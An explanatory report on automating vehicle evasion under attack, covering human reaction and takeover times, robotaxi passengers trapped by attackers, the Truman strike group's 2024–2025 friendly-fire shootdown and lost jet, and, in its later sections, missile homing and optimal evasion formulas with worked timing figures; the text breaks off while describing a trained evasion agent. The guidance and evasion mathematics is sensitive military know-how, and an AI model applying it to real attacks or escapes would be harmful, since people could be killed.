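# Automated evasive manoeuvres for vehicles under attack, and whether to trust them over human operators

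## Evasive manoeuvres and who may command them

An evasive manoeuvre is a sudden change of path or speed to escape a threat. For most of the history of vehicles, drivers, pilots and ships' crews performed these manoeuvres by hand. Engineers have since automated part of this work, first to prevent accidents and more recently to escape attacks. In some vehicles, the computer now acts without waiting for human approval.

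In late 2025, test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California were flying the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified to test automation, when they received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile. The onboard AI flew the escape while the pilot did nothing, according to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*.

A few weeks later, in January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a driverless Waymo taxi when a man began punching its windows and shouting that he wanted to kill them. Driverless cars stop when a person is close, so the taxi stayed where it was for about six minutes, until the man had moved far enough away (*Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, The Star, 2026).

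For both vehicles, the question is who or what should have the authority to decide whether the vehicle moves during an attack, and what the people aboard should be able to do about it.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

Every evasion has four steps: detecting the threat, deciding that it is an attack, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. These steps closely follow a general model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who separated acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Designers can automate each step to a different degree, so a cockpit may have a fully automatic missile warning but leave the escape manoeuvre entirely to the pilot.

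Detection can fail by missing a real threat or by reporting one that does not exist. Pilots can miss an aircraft on a collision course because it looks almost motionless, with little movement to catch their attention until it is very close. The US Federal Aviation Administration describes this problem in *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022). Electronic sensors also have blind spots, and an enemy can spoof them by sending signals that cause false readings.

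Evading an attack differs from ordinary accident prevention because it requires deciding whether something is an attack. Speed and direction are enough to work out whether an approaching aircraft will hit, but not whether a person standing one metre from the bumper is a pedestrian or an assailant. Missing an attack leaves the passengers where the attacker wants them, while mistaking a harmless person for an attacker makes the car swerve away, perhaps into someone else.

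Even when the threat is real, the chosen manoeuvre can be the wrong one, and sometimes no manoeuvre will work. An aircraft diving away from a missile may hit the ground, and a car reversing away from an attacker may hit a bystander.

People carrying out a manoeuvre can confidently make the wrong movement. The experiment in *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* gave airline pilots a false sensation of banking, then showed them the instrument that displays the aircraft's true attitude. They responded in about two seconds on average. They made their worst errors when they felt a bank in the opposite direction to the one shown, though too few pilots erred for a statistical test. A hard turn can also make a pilot black out. A computer has neither problem, but it uses the same control surfaces, tyres and brakes, and it cannot make a heavy vehicle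 change direction instantly.

### The time budget

How much of this a person can do depends on a simple subtraction:

time available = distance ÷ closing speed

margin = time available − (time to detect + decide + choose + carry out)

The margin is the time the vehicle has left to get out of the way once it begins to respond. If the margin is negative, the threat arrives before the vehicle begins to respond.

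Take a missile 5 kilometres away, closing at 900 metres per second. The time available is 5,000 ÷ 900, or about 5.6 seconds. Against this one can set a chart that the FAA prints for pilots who have had no warning and must spot another aircraft by eye. Its entries fit the four steps fairly well:

| Step | What the pilot and aircraft do | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | See an object (0.1), recognise an aircraft (1.0) | 1.1 |
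| Decide that it is a threat | Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 |
| Choose | Settle on a left or right turn | 4.0 |
| Carry out | Move the muscles (0.4), wait for the aircraft to respond (2.0) | 2.4 |
| Total | | 12.5 |

The margin is minus 6.9 seconds. This pilot would need to see the missile from more than 11 kilometres away to have any chance.

That comparison is unfair to military pilots, because the chart rests on US Navy data about potential mid-air collisions, and a fighter crew has warning equipment and training that a surprised private pilot lacks. But even if the warning is instant and always right, so that detecting the threat and judging it real take no time, the remaining 6.4 seconds are still too long. If drill has also made the choice of manoeuvre a habit, the response takes only 2.4 seconds, which leaves the aircraft about 3.2 seconds to move. Training can therefore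 make a human response workable at this range, but only by removing most of the deliberation from it.

An attacker, unlike a stray aircraft on a converging course, will try to shrink the time available by firing from closer in or from an unwatched direction. RAF Stories, a collection of Royal Air Force recollections, tells of Flight Lieutenant David Waddington, whose Tornado bomber was shot down over Iraq in 1991, and puts the interval between seeing the missile and impact at 3.5 seconds. The same drilled response would leave about 1.1 seconds there. The loss is worse than it sounds, because distance moved under steady acceleration grows with the square of the time. An aircraft pulling sideways at five times the force of gravity shifts about 240 metres in 3.2 seconds and only about 30 metres in 1.1. (A guided missile turns too, so these are not miss distances.)

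Reflexes account for very little of the human delay. In *Effects of Temporal Characteristics on Pilots Perceiving Audiovisual Warning Signals*, participants reacted to a warning sound in 0.22 seconds and to a visual warning in 0.25. In the FAA chart, realising what is happening and choosing what to do take 9 of the 12.5 seconds. This complicates the argument, because the seconds a machine saves are mostly those a person would spend exercising judgement, which is the main reason for wanting a person there.

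### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers classify human supervision by the person's place in the machine's "loop" of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts by itself and nobody can intervene in time. An override is a control that lets a person cancel or replace the machine's action.

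The terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from the debate over autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions under which a weapon is "on the loop" if an operator can override it, and "out of the loop" if it can select targets and use force without human input. These definitions omit the time available to the operator, which is the main concern in an evasive manoeuvre. A jet may have a disconnect button and still leave its pilot out of the loop in practice if a missile arrives before the pilot can decide whether to press it. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, have suggested dropping the loop terms for weapons because they falsely imply continuous human oversight. The terms remain useful for vehicles if one asks each time how many seconds the person has to intervene.

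The best measurements of this come from research on automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people resuming control after an alert or a critical event. The average time was 2.72 seconds overall, 2.25 in urgent situations and 3.61 when people were holding a device. Nearly all the studies used simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a shorter average, 1.14 seconds, calculated from manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The paper defines the "takeover buffer" as the time budget minus the takeover time, which can be negative.

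A driver who has 5.6 seconds and needs 2.25 to take over has more than 3 to spare, but this margin may make an override look more usable than it is. Takeover time ends at the first deliberate input, which researchers commonly detect as a turn of the steering wheel beyond 2 degrees or a press of the brake beyond 10 per cent, and a driver can make that input before understanding what is going on.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and mark which were faster or slower. Accuracy about the layout stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but accuracy about relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

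Together, the two kinds of study show why a right to override can be worth little. A driver can take the wheel in 2 seconds but may need 7 or more to understand the scene. In between, the driver can change the manoeuvre but has no good basis for doing so. Liang and colleagues call the result "rush control", and the earlier experiments they review link tight time budgets with over-reaction and poorer driving. In one simulator study that Lu and colleagues describe, few participants who had 2 seconds got past a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 did considerably better. An override improves safety only if people prevent more harm by stopping bad manoeuvres than they cause by spoiling good ones, and there is no reason to expect that when they have less than a certain number of seconds to respond.

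None of these experiments involved an attacker, who could choose the moment of greatest distraction and disguise what was happening. On the other hand, a fighter pilot watching for missiles knows far more about the situation at the outset than a motorist looking up from a telephone. The exact thresholds will not carry over to a cockpit, but there will probably still be a delay between taking control and understanding the situation.

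Fulop's problem in San Francisco was the reverse. Six minutes was enough time for the passengers to understand the situation and call the police and Waymo, but they had no authority over the car. The software does not let riders take over the driving, and Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while someone stood nearby. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that another rider spent about ten minutes in much the same position in May 2026. An override would have helped these passengers a great deal, but it would also have let a frightened person drive into someone, which complicates the case for it.

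### Written rules and learned agents

"The machine" covers two different technologies. In older, rule-based automation, engineers specify when the system acts and what it does. A ground-avoidance system, for example, predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the terrain and commands a recovery when a collision is close. The US Air Force has fielded one called Auto GCAS since 2014, and Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the newer missile-evasion work to it. The two have a similar purpose but arrive at their manoeuvres differently.

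The newer kind is an agent, a program trained to choose the vehicle's control actions. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. For the missile-evasion flights, Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes training that took hours and ran through billions of simulated missions. No one specifies the manoeuvres in advance, and *Aerospace America* reports that the agents sometimes flew escapes that a fighter pilot did not recognise as standard technique.

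Trusting a learned agent requires different evidence from trusting a written rule. An engineer can read a written rule, work out when it will trigger and test the boundary cases. The usual danger is a situation that the rule's writers did not foresee, or an opponent who has worked out the rule. People who trap robotaxi passengers by standing in front of the car are exploiting such a rule, and they need no technical skill to do it. A learned agent may cope with far more variety, but its designers cannot look up its behaviour in a list of rules. They have to fly it through many cases and infer how it will perform in the rest. An enemy has every reason to look for gaps in the agent's training, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article on fighter aircraft from the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, warns that gaps or planted errors in the training material can produce dangerous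 decisions.

### The case for the machine and the case for the person

Speed is the most obvious argument for automation, and at 5.6 seconds it may be decisive. The next is consistency. A computer does not tire on the tenth hour of a patrol, and it stays conscious through turns that would make a pilot black out, which JAPCC considers one of automation's most compelling advantages. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, reports a similar argument from advocates of full autonomy, who say that it improves survival and processes more information without the limits of human emotion and endurance. After five men surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, a passenger told the newspaper that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse.

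In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI beat a human fighter pilot in every simulated engagement. JAPCC points out that the program received exact data about its opponent, which no real sensor supplies. The claim that such AI works only with perfect data has since become harder to defend. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights of the X-62A, in which the agent used an operational sensor to find a live target. However, intercepting an aircraft is a different task from escaping a missile, and a target that does not jam or deceive the sensor is easy by wartime standards.

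The first argument for human operators is that they may know the context. A person may know that a warning receiver has been faulty all week, that the fast-moving contact is probably a friendly aircraft, or that the man at the window is asking for help. JAPCC doubts how well AI will respond to anomalies that call for "feeling or intuition", and the Lieber Institute recalls a Russian officer whose refusal to act narrowly averted a nuclear launch in response to a supposed attack. That is a powerful example, but such a decision takes minutes. It supports relying on human judgement when there is time to use it, but is weak evidence for doing so when a missile is 5 kilometres away.

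Someone must answer for a manoeuvre that kills a wingman or a pedestrian, however little time there was to decide, but it seems unfair to blame a pilot who had no chance to intervene. JAPCC considers the pilot and the programmer but concludes that the responsible person will most probably be the commander who ordered the mission. It also outlines a compromise in which the AI normally advises and takes control only when survival requires it, much as existing flight computers step in when a pilot exceeds the aircraft's limits. A human then decides before the flight which threats the system may respond to without approval and how violently it may manoeuvre with people aboard.

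## Human crews under fire: the Truman carrier group in the Red Sea, 2024–2025

Automated evasion should be judged against how people perform under attack, including their mistakes. The US Navy published unusually detailed evidence of that performance in December 2025, when it released investigations into a series of mishaps around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier and its escorts had been in the Red Sea fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen that was firing missiles and drones at ships. In one incident, an escort shot down one of the carrier's own jets and nearly hit another. In a second, a jet rolled overboard as the carrier turned to avoid a missile.

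### Two missiles within about a minute

The carrier's aircraft set off to strike Yemen at about 5 p.m. on 21 December 2024. The group was without Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities, from about 6 until just after 9, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which quotes at length from the 152-page investigation. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Navy had anticipated, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran the group's air defence, and he called his superiors to voice concern. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to an official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

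As the jets returned, some radio calls went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship had cut back its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The ship's Identification Friend or Foe system (IFF), which sends a coded query to an aircraft and expects a coded reply, had been failing on and off during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets approaching the carrier therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

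The mistake followed fairly naturally from the crew's beliefs that all the friendly aircraft were back, that the identification system worked and that the group was under missile attack. If all three were true, an unknown object flying towards the ships probably was a missile, but the first two were false. The investigators still called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", because it was wrong given all the information available to him.

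At 11:25 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time, the Gettysburg fired an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at the first jet. It fired another at the second jet within about a minute and targeted a third jet without firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the strike group's admiral, did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

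Once the first missile was in the air, a cease-fire order could have saved only the second jet, and only if it came within the first of those five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigation found the admiral should have stopped the second shot. To save the first jet, someone had to speak up before 11:25, and the investigators concluded that watch crews across the group had the information and the time to prevent the incident.

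The jet crews had far less time. The first jet, fitted out as a refuelling tanker, was on its approach to land. Its pilot and weapon systems officer saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was going after a drone they had been looking for. They realised they were the target only when it reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. The pilot asked his colleague whether he wanted to eject, decided they had no other option, and pulled the handle. He had just looked up at his open parachute when he heard what he took to be the missile exploding, so they can have had only a few seconds to spare.

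The second crew saw that explosion, then watched another missile turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners to outrun it. "Give it one more second," he told his weapon systems officer, with his hand on the ejection handle. They saw its motor burn out. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and ended up in the sea.

It is unclear how much the afterburners helped. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* says the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, which does not quite match the crew's description. If so, the pilot's manoeuvre may have mattered little.

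The Navy found the first crew's ejection justified and said the second crew, which did not eject, would have been justified in ejecting too, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Investigators thus accepted different responses to nearly the same threat, so there may be no single correct response to use when scoring a machine against human pilots. The crews also differed in what they knew beforehand. The first had to work out that a missile from their own side was coming for them, while the second had just watched this happen to another crew.

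### The carrier's turn

On 28 April 2025 the Truman itself had to evade a medium-range ballistic missile. The bridge ordered sharp turns and increased speed to 30 knots, about 56 kilometres per hour. Procedure also required the crew to shut the hangar doors. Sailors had released a Super Hornet that was blocking one door from its tie-downs and begun to move it, but nobody told them that the ship was about to turn.

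As the deck tilted, the jet rolled backwards towards the edge, dragging the small tractor that was positioning it. The sailor in the cockpit tried to brake, but the crew later told investigators that the wheels kept turning freely. The sailor and the tractor's driver jumped clear just before the jet and tractor went over the side.

Even a modest deck tilt can pull an aircraft away from the sailors handling it. For illustration, if a 20-tonne aircraft stands on a deck that leans 5 degrees, gravity pulls it downhill with a force equal to the weight of about 1.7 tonnes, which is more than a handful of sailors can hold. With no brakes and no friction, it accelerates at 9.8 × sin 5°, or 0.85 metres per second squared, and travels nearly 11 metres in the first five seconds.

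The investigators found that the turn was not excessive and that the ship had leaned further on other occasions. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, names failure of the aircraft's brakes as the primary cause and poor communication between the bridge, flight deck control and hangar bay control as a contributing one. However, the aircraft is on the seabed, and Associated Press notes that the investigators could not establish why the brakes failed to hold. The investigators also recommended withdrawing the qualification of the sailor responsible for braking, who had shown gaps in knowledge of the system. The deck was also dirtier and more slippery than usual, partly because constant combat flying had disrupted the scrubbing that the crew normally did every ten days.

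The communication finding matters more for automation. Fleet Forces Command says everyone acted within standard procedure, which suggests the procedure had a gap. The investigators thought proper communication would probably have kept the jet tied down throughout the turn. The Navy has since changed the procedure.

The ship lost a $36 million aircraft and a $61,000 tractor in the evasive turn. The U.S. Navy first reported that one sailor had a minor injury, although according to the later summary nobody was hurt. That is a small loss compared with the threat from a ballistic missile aimed at a ship with thousands of people aboard, and the bridge crew was surely right to turn. But the turn put the hangar crew in danger, and a computer programmed only to get the ship away from the missile would have done the same. A computer could at least sound an alarm in the hangar as it moved the rudder,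 which would give the sailors a chance to run, though probably not to chain down a jet. To protect the aircraft as well, the system would have to delay the turn or make it gentler, and someone would have to decide beforehand how much extra risk from the missile to accept.

### What surprise does to trained pilots

Simulator experiments can show how the same people perform with and without warning, which combat investigations cannot. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same emergency twice, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down, which can feel wrong when they are losing height.

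All the pilots had a briefing on the recovery procedure and then practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. The researchers told them that the expected stall would come as they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, the researchers led them to believe that this part of the session was over and that they would now judge sensory illusions. Then, just as a simulated tailwind cut the aircraft's airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, someone asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale mounted beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first, and the rest had the expected one first.

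Surprised pilots took 4.12 seconds to make their first significant control input, against 2.02 seconds when they expected the stall. They also followed the procedure less well:

| Part of the procedure | Pilots who met it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 | 0.69 |
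| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 | 1.23 |
| Keep the load on the wings low enough to avoid another stall warning | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 | 3 | 0.85 |

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two means in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. No pilot met more of the four criteria when surprised than when forewarned, and eight of the 20 met at least two fewer.

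The extra 2.1 seconds would be very dangerous under fire. They would leave the drilled pilot in the earlier missile example about 1.1 seconds to move the aircraft, down from about 3.2.

The figure may not apply directly to combat. The sickness question drew the pilots' eyes away from their instruments, so the delay reflects distraction as well as surprise, as the researchers acknowledge. They also excluded anyone with air force experience, and a fighter crew in a war zone expects missiles more than an airline pilot expects a stall. Even so, the first Super Hornet's crew did not expect a missile from their own cruiser.

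Every pilot in the experiment recovered, but they lost an average of 186 feet (about 57 metres) more height when surprised. Most of the delay came before they touched the controls, and once they began the recovery, they took no longer to complete it than before.

Surprise differs from startle, the jolt of body and mind that follows something sudden and threatening. A pilot can be surprised by a silent instrument failure, or startled by thunder that was forecast. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by having 26 professional pilots fly eight simulated scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike and cargo breaking loose. During each, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Pilots who reported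 a stronger startle responded more slowly to the numbers, but the researchers found no significant association between surprise and response speed.

This study and the stall experiment measured different things, so their results need not conflict. A pilot has to understand the emergency to recover from an unexpected stall, but not to sort odd numbers from even. It seems plausible that startle slows thinking in general and that surprise mainly hurts when the pilot has to replace a wrong idea of what is happening. An unexpected missile could easily cause both problems.

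Training helps with some of this. The pilots in the stall experiment had practised the recovery that same day and still struggled with it when surprised, so recent practice alone is a weak defence. Their practice was short, though, and the researchers do not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise better. Varied practice seems to work better than repetition. In a simulator comparison of 20 airline pilots, ten rehearsed engine and rudder failures in an unpredictable order and ten in a predictable one. The unpredictable group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but later understood and handled a new emergency better when it was built on the same principles. They did no better when an unrelated fault gave them a false airspeed reading, or in a plain test of manual flying. This kind of training apparently teaches pilots to recognise problems related to those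 they practised, but does little to prepare them for others.

Another approach is to teach pilots a memorised routine for collecting themselves. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues tested one in a simulated light aircraft (*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*). The routine begins with a pause, so it is poorly suited to a missile a few seconds away, however useful it may be after an engine failure. It is also uncertain how far experience protects a pilot. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists the effect of expertise among the questions that still need research.

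### What a faster machine would have changed

The pilots in the stall experiment responded slowly and then made handling errors, and the case for automation is strongest for these two faults. A computer that detects a stall correctly does not need the two extra seconds taken by pilots who were expecting something else. However, neither Red Sea loss came mainly from poor handling. The Gettysburg's missiles flew where the crew sent them, and investigators considered the Truman's turn acceptable.

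The Gettysburg's crew misidentified their target. A faster system with the same faulty information would have made the same mistake and fired sooner, leaving less time for anyone to object. Much of that information came from machines. Associated Press reports that investigators faulted sailors in the ship's combat centre for relying too heavily on technology, and Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the automated combat system these ships use.

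Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its report and relied on people who knew parts of the story, so it carries less weight than the investigation. By his account, the ship's missile system automatically queries a target before firing and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He says software faults delayed some of those replies and other identifying messages that night. If he is right, the ship had an automatic safeguard against this error, and it failed because the system was designed to continue when it received no reply.

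Eyer also describes two communication failures. One operator on the Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through. Faster and more reliable data links would have helped with the first problem. The second depends on whether people are willing to challenge a commander, and the official investigation also found a lack of "forceful backup". The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group, which probably made such challenges harder.

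The strike group was using what Eyer calls "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless a superior cancels the action. A human on the loop supervises a machine in the same way, but here the officers were supervising a ship's crew. They were experienced and had full authority to stop the firing, but did not do so in time. Pilots who monitor an AI at the controls have a similar veto, often with only seconds to use it.

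The Navy investigated these incidents because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate a human error rate. Air Force Times cites a chart in the report showing more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces since October 2023, and crews evidently got many decisions right. Without knowing how many friendly aircraft returned safely through similar confusion, nobody can say whether a machine that misidentified one in a thousand would do better or worse than human crews.

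Blame fell mostly on individuals, though the investigators thought people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Gettysburg's captain left his post in January 2025, and the Navy has declined to say who else it disciplined or how.

Automation might have helped most in the first jet, whose crew lost time because they assumed that a missile from their own cruiser was aimed at something else. A system that responded only to the missile's path could have begun to manoeuvre as soon as the missile changed course. The jet, a tanker on its landing approach, might still not have escaped, and its crew thought that it could not. Designers would also face pressure to build the crew's assumption into such a system, because warships defending a carrier fire missiles near friendly aircraft, and a jet that dodged every one of them would be very hard to land.

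## Learning to evade a missile in simulation

Researchers study missile evasion with equations and simulators because they can't fire thousands of live missiles at crewed aircraft to find out which escapes work. Since the 1970s, engineers have calculated the best escape for simplified models of missiles and aircraft. More recently, researchers have trained software agents to find escapes by trial and error. In both cases, a successful escape exploits the limits of the missile's steering.

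### How a missile homes

A homing missile carries a sensor, called a seeker, that measures the direction to the target. The straight line from missile to target is the line of sight. If this line keeps the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide, which is also why an aircraft on a collision course looks almost motionless to a pilot. The missile therefore steers to stop the line from rotating. Many missiles do this by proportional navigation, which has lasted for decades because it is simple and needs little information about the target, according to Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*. The rule is:

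commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

The commanded acceleration is how hard the guidance computer orders the missile to turn. The designer chooses N, usually between 3 and 5. The closing speed is in metres per second and the rotation rate in radians per second. With N set to 4, a closing speed of 900 metres per second and a line rotating by 1 degree (0.0175 radians) each second, the commanded acceleration is 4 × 900 × 0.0175, or 63 metres per second squared, which is about 6.4 times the acceleration due to gravity (6.4 g).

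The miss distance is the gap between missile and target at their closest approach. *Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010) explains that a missile with a fragmentation warhead only has to pass within the warhead's lethal radius, not touch its target. An aircraft can therefore avoid a direct hit and still be destroyed. Palumbo's examples of such missiles include the SM-2, the type that the Gettysburg fired at the two Super Hornets.

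Missiles usually turn much harder than aircraft, but not instantly. The seeker lags behind the moving target, the computer needs time to smooth noisy measurements, and the fins and body take time to respond. In *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques*, Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010) derive proportional navigation as the best possible guidance rule only by assuming, among other things, that the missile responds instantly and the target does not manoeuvre. Hayoun and Shima (2017) argue in *Necessary Conditions for Hit to Kill in Missile Interception Engagements* that whether a missile can catch an evading target depends first on how hard and how quickly it can manoeuvre.

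There is also a limit to how hard it can turn. At low altitude the limit is the strength of its structure, and at high altitude it is the angle at which the missile can meet the thin air. The same steering rule can be written in another form that shows when this limit matters:

commanded acceleration = N × predicted miss ÷ (time to impact)²

The predicted miss is the distance by which the missile would pass the target if neither turned again. If it is 34 metres and N is 3, the missile needs 2.6 g to correct the error with 2 seconds left, 10.4 g with 1 second left, and about 42 g with half a second left. Once the command exceeds the missile's limit, the missile cannot turn hard enough to correct the error. If that happens just before impact, it may miss by a wide margin.

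Energy also limits the missile. Turning creates drag, which slows the missile, and a slower missile cannot turn as hard. Palumbo and colleagues note that proportional navigation loses too much speed in the middle of a long flight, so designers prefer methods that save speed for the end. If a target prolongs the chase, the missile may be slower and less able to turn when it arrives.

### When to turn

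An aircraft accelerating sideways moves ½ × acceleration × time², so at 7 g it moves about 34 metres in one second and 137 in two. Turning earlier moves the aircraft further, but also gives a missile that keeps correcting more time to respond. If the aircraft begins a turn and holds it, the line of sight starts to rotate, the missile turns in response, and given long enough it removes almost all of the error.

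A simple case shows the trade-off. For a missile with N = 3, a single response lag of T seconds and no limit on its acceleration, the equations have an exact solution:

miss distance = ½ × a × t² × e^(−t/T)

Here a is the aircraft's sideways acceleration and t is the time before impact at which it starts to turn. The first part is the ordinary sideways movement. The last factor is the share of it that the missile fails to correct. For a 7 g turn and a lag of 1 second:

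| Turn starts before impact | Sideways movement | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 34 m | 12.6 m |
| 2 seconds | 137 m | 18.6 m |
| 4 seconds | 549 m | 10.1 m |
| 6 seconds | 1,236 m | 3.1 m |

The best moment to turn is always 2T before impact, where T is the missile's lag. Against a warhead with a lethal radius of 10 metres, a turn 2 seconds before impact succeeds comfortably, while a turn 6 seconds before impact fails. If the missile's lag is only half a second, the best possible turn makes it miss by 4.6 metres, so no timing saves the aircraft.

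In *A Target/Missile Engagement Scenario Using Classical Proportional Navigation*, Lukenbill (1990) reached a similar result with a slightly more detailed missile, with a 1-second lag in its autopilot and a 0.1-second lag in its seeker. The best moment for a hard turn was about 2 seconds before impact, when the missile was about 1,500 metres away. An 8 g turn at that point made the missile miss by 43 metres. Lukenbill warns that the programs were not fully validated. The timing is more dependable than the miss distance because it agrees with the simple formula.

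Such a narrow window favours a machine. The drilled pilot in the earlier example takes 2.4 seconds to move the controls and get a response from the aircraft, so the pilot would have to judge the best moment by eye and act before it arrived. A computer can time the turn to a fraction of a second if it knows the missile's distance and closing speed.

Turning early can still be worthwhile because an aircraft that turns its tail to the missile lowers the closing speed and lengthens the chase. It can then save its hardest turn for the end.

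### Calculated escapes

Studies from 1977 onwards found that the best manoeuvre against a missile of this kind is "bang-bang", in which the aircraft always accelerates as hard as it can, first to one side and then to the other. After a well-timed reversal, the missile is still turning the wrong way. *Optimal evasion against a proportionally guided pursuer* (1986), a Virginia Tech thesis, worked out such escapes for movement in two dimensions at constant speed, and also considered more than one pursuer.

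The early solutions assumed that the aircraft had complete information about itself and the missile. Mudrik and Oshman (2025), in *Bang-Bang Evasion*, proved that a bang-bang escape, which uses only the two extreme steering commands, can still be optimal when the aircraft has only noisy measurements. In their model, the final miss depends linearly on each command, and the quantity to maximise, such as the square of the miss distance, is a bowl-shaped function of the miss. Such a function is highest at one end of its range, so one of the two extreme commands is always at least as good as anything between them. This remains true when the missile's state is uncertain, because the average of bowl-shaped functions is also bowl-shaped.

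The proof leaves the problem of when to switch. At 100 decisions a second, a three-second engagement has 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of left and right, far too many to check. Mudrik and Oshman's shortcut compares only the next command. It estimates the result of full left and full right, treats the aircraft's own later commands as random, and takes the better option. They tested it in 10,000 simulated engagements against three standard patterns of evasion:

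| Evasion | Average miss | Chance of a kill if the lethal radius is 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated switches between full left and full right | 2.55 m | about 0.2 |
| Random switches between full left and full right | 1.75 m | 0.4 |
| Smooth random turns | 0.40 m | about 0.9 |
| Regular weaving | 0.51 m | about 0.9 |

Even random reversals did much better than weaving, and timing them well halved the danger again. But in about 95 per cent of the calculated escapes the missile missed by less than 6 metres, so a warhead with a lethal radius of 10 metres would have destroyed nearly every aircraft. The test was harsh, because each engagement began only about 3 seconds before impact and the missile could pull 27 g against the aircraft's 9. The researchers also gave the missile the aircraft's steering commands, an advantage they doubt a real missile would have.

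### An agent for missiles detected late

Calculated solutions usually reduce the aircraft to a point that can accelerate sideways. A real aircraft has to roll before it can turn, loses speed in the turn and responds differently at different altitudes. An agent trained in a flight simulator can learn to cope with these complications without anyone having to solve the equations.

In *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile*, Niu, Zhou and Xiong (2025) trained a program to fly a simulated F-16 against missiles detected at short range. Each engagement began with the aircraft at an altitude of 3,000 to 9,000 metres, flying at 280 to 470 metres per second. The missile appeared 5 to 15 kilometres away, from any horizontal direction, and flew at a constant speed of 800 to 1,400 metres per second. It steered by proportional navigation and could pull 40 to 50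 g. It had 25 seconds to come within 10 metres of the aircraft.

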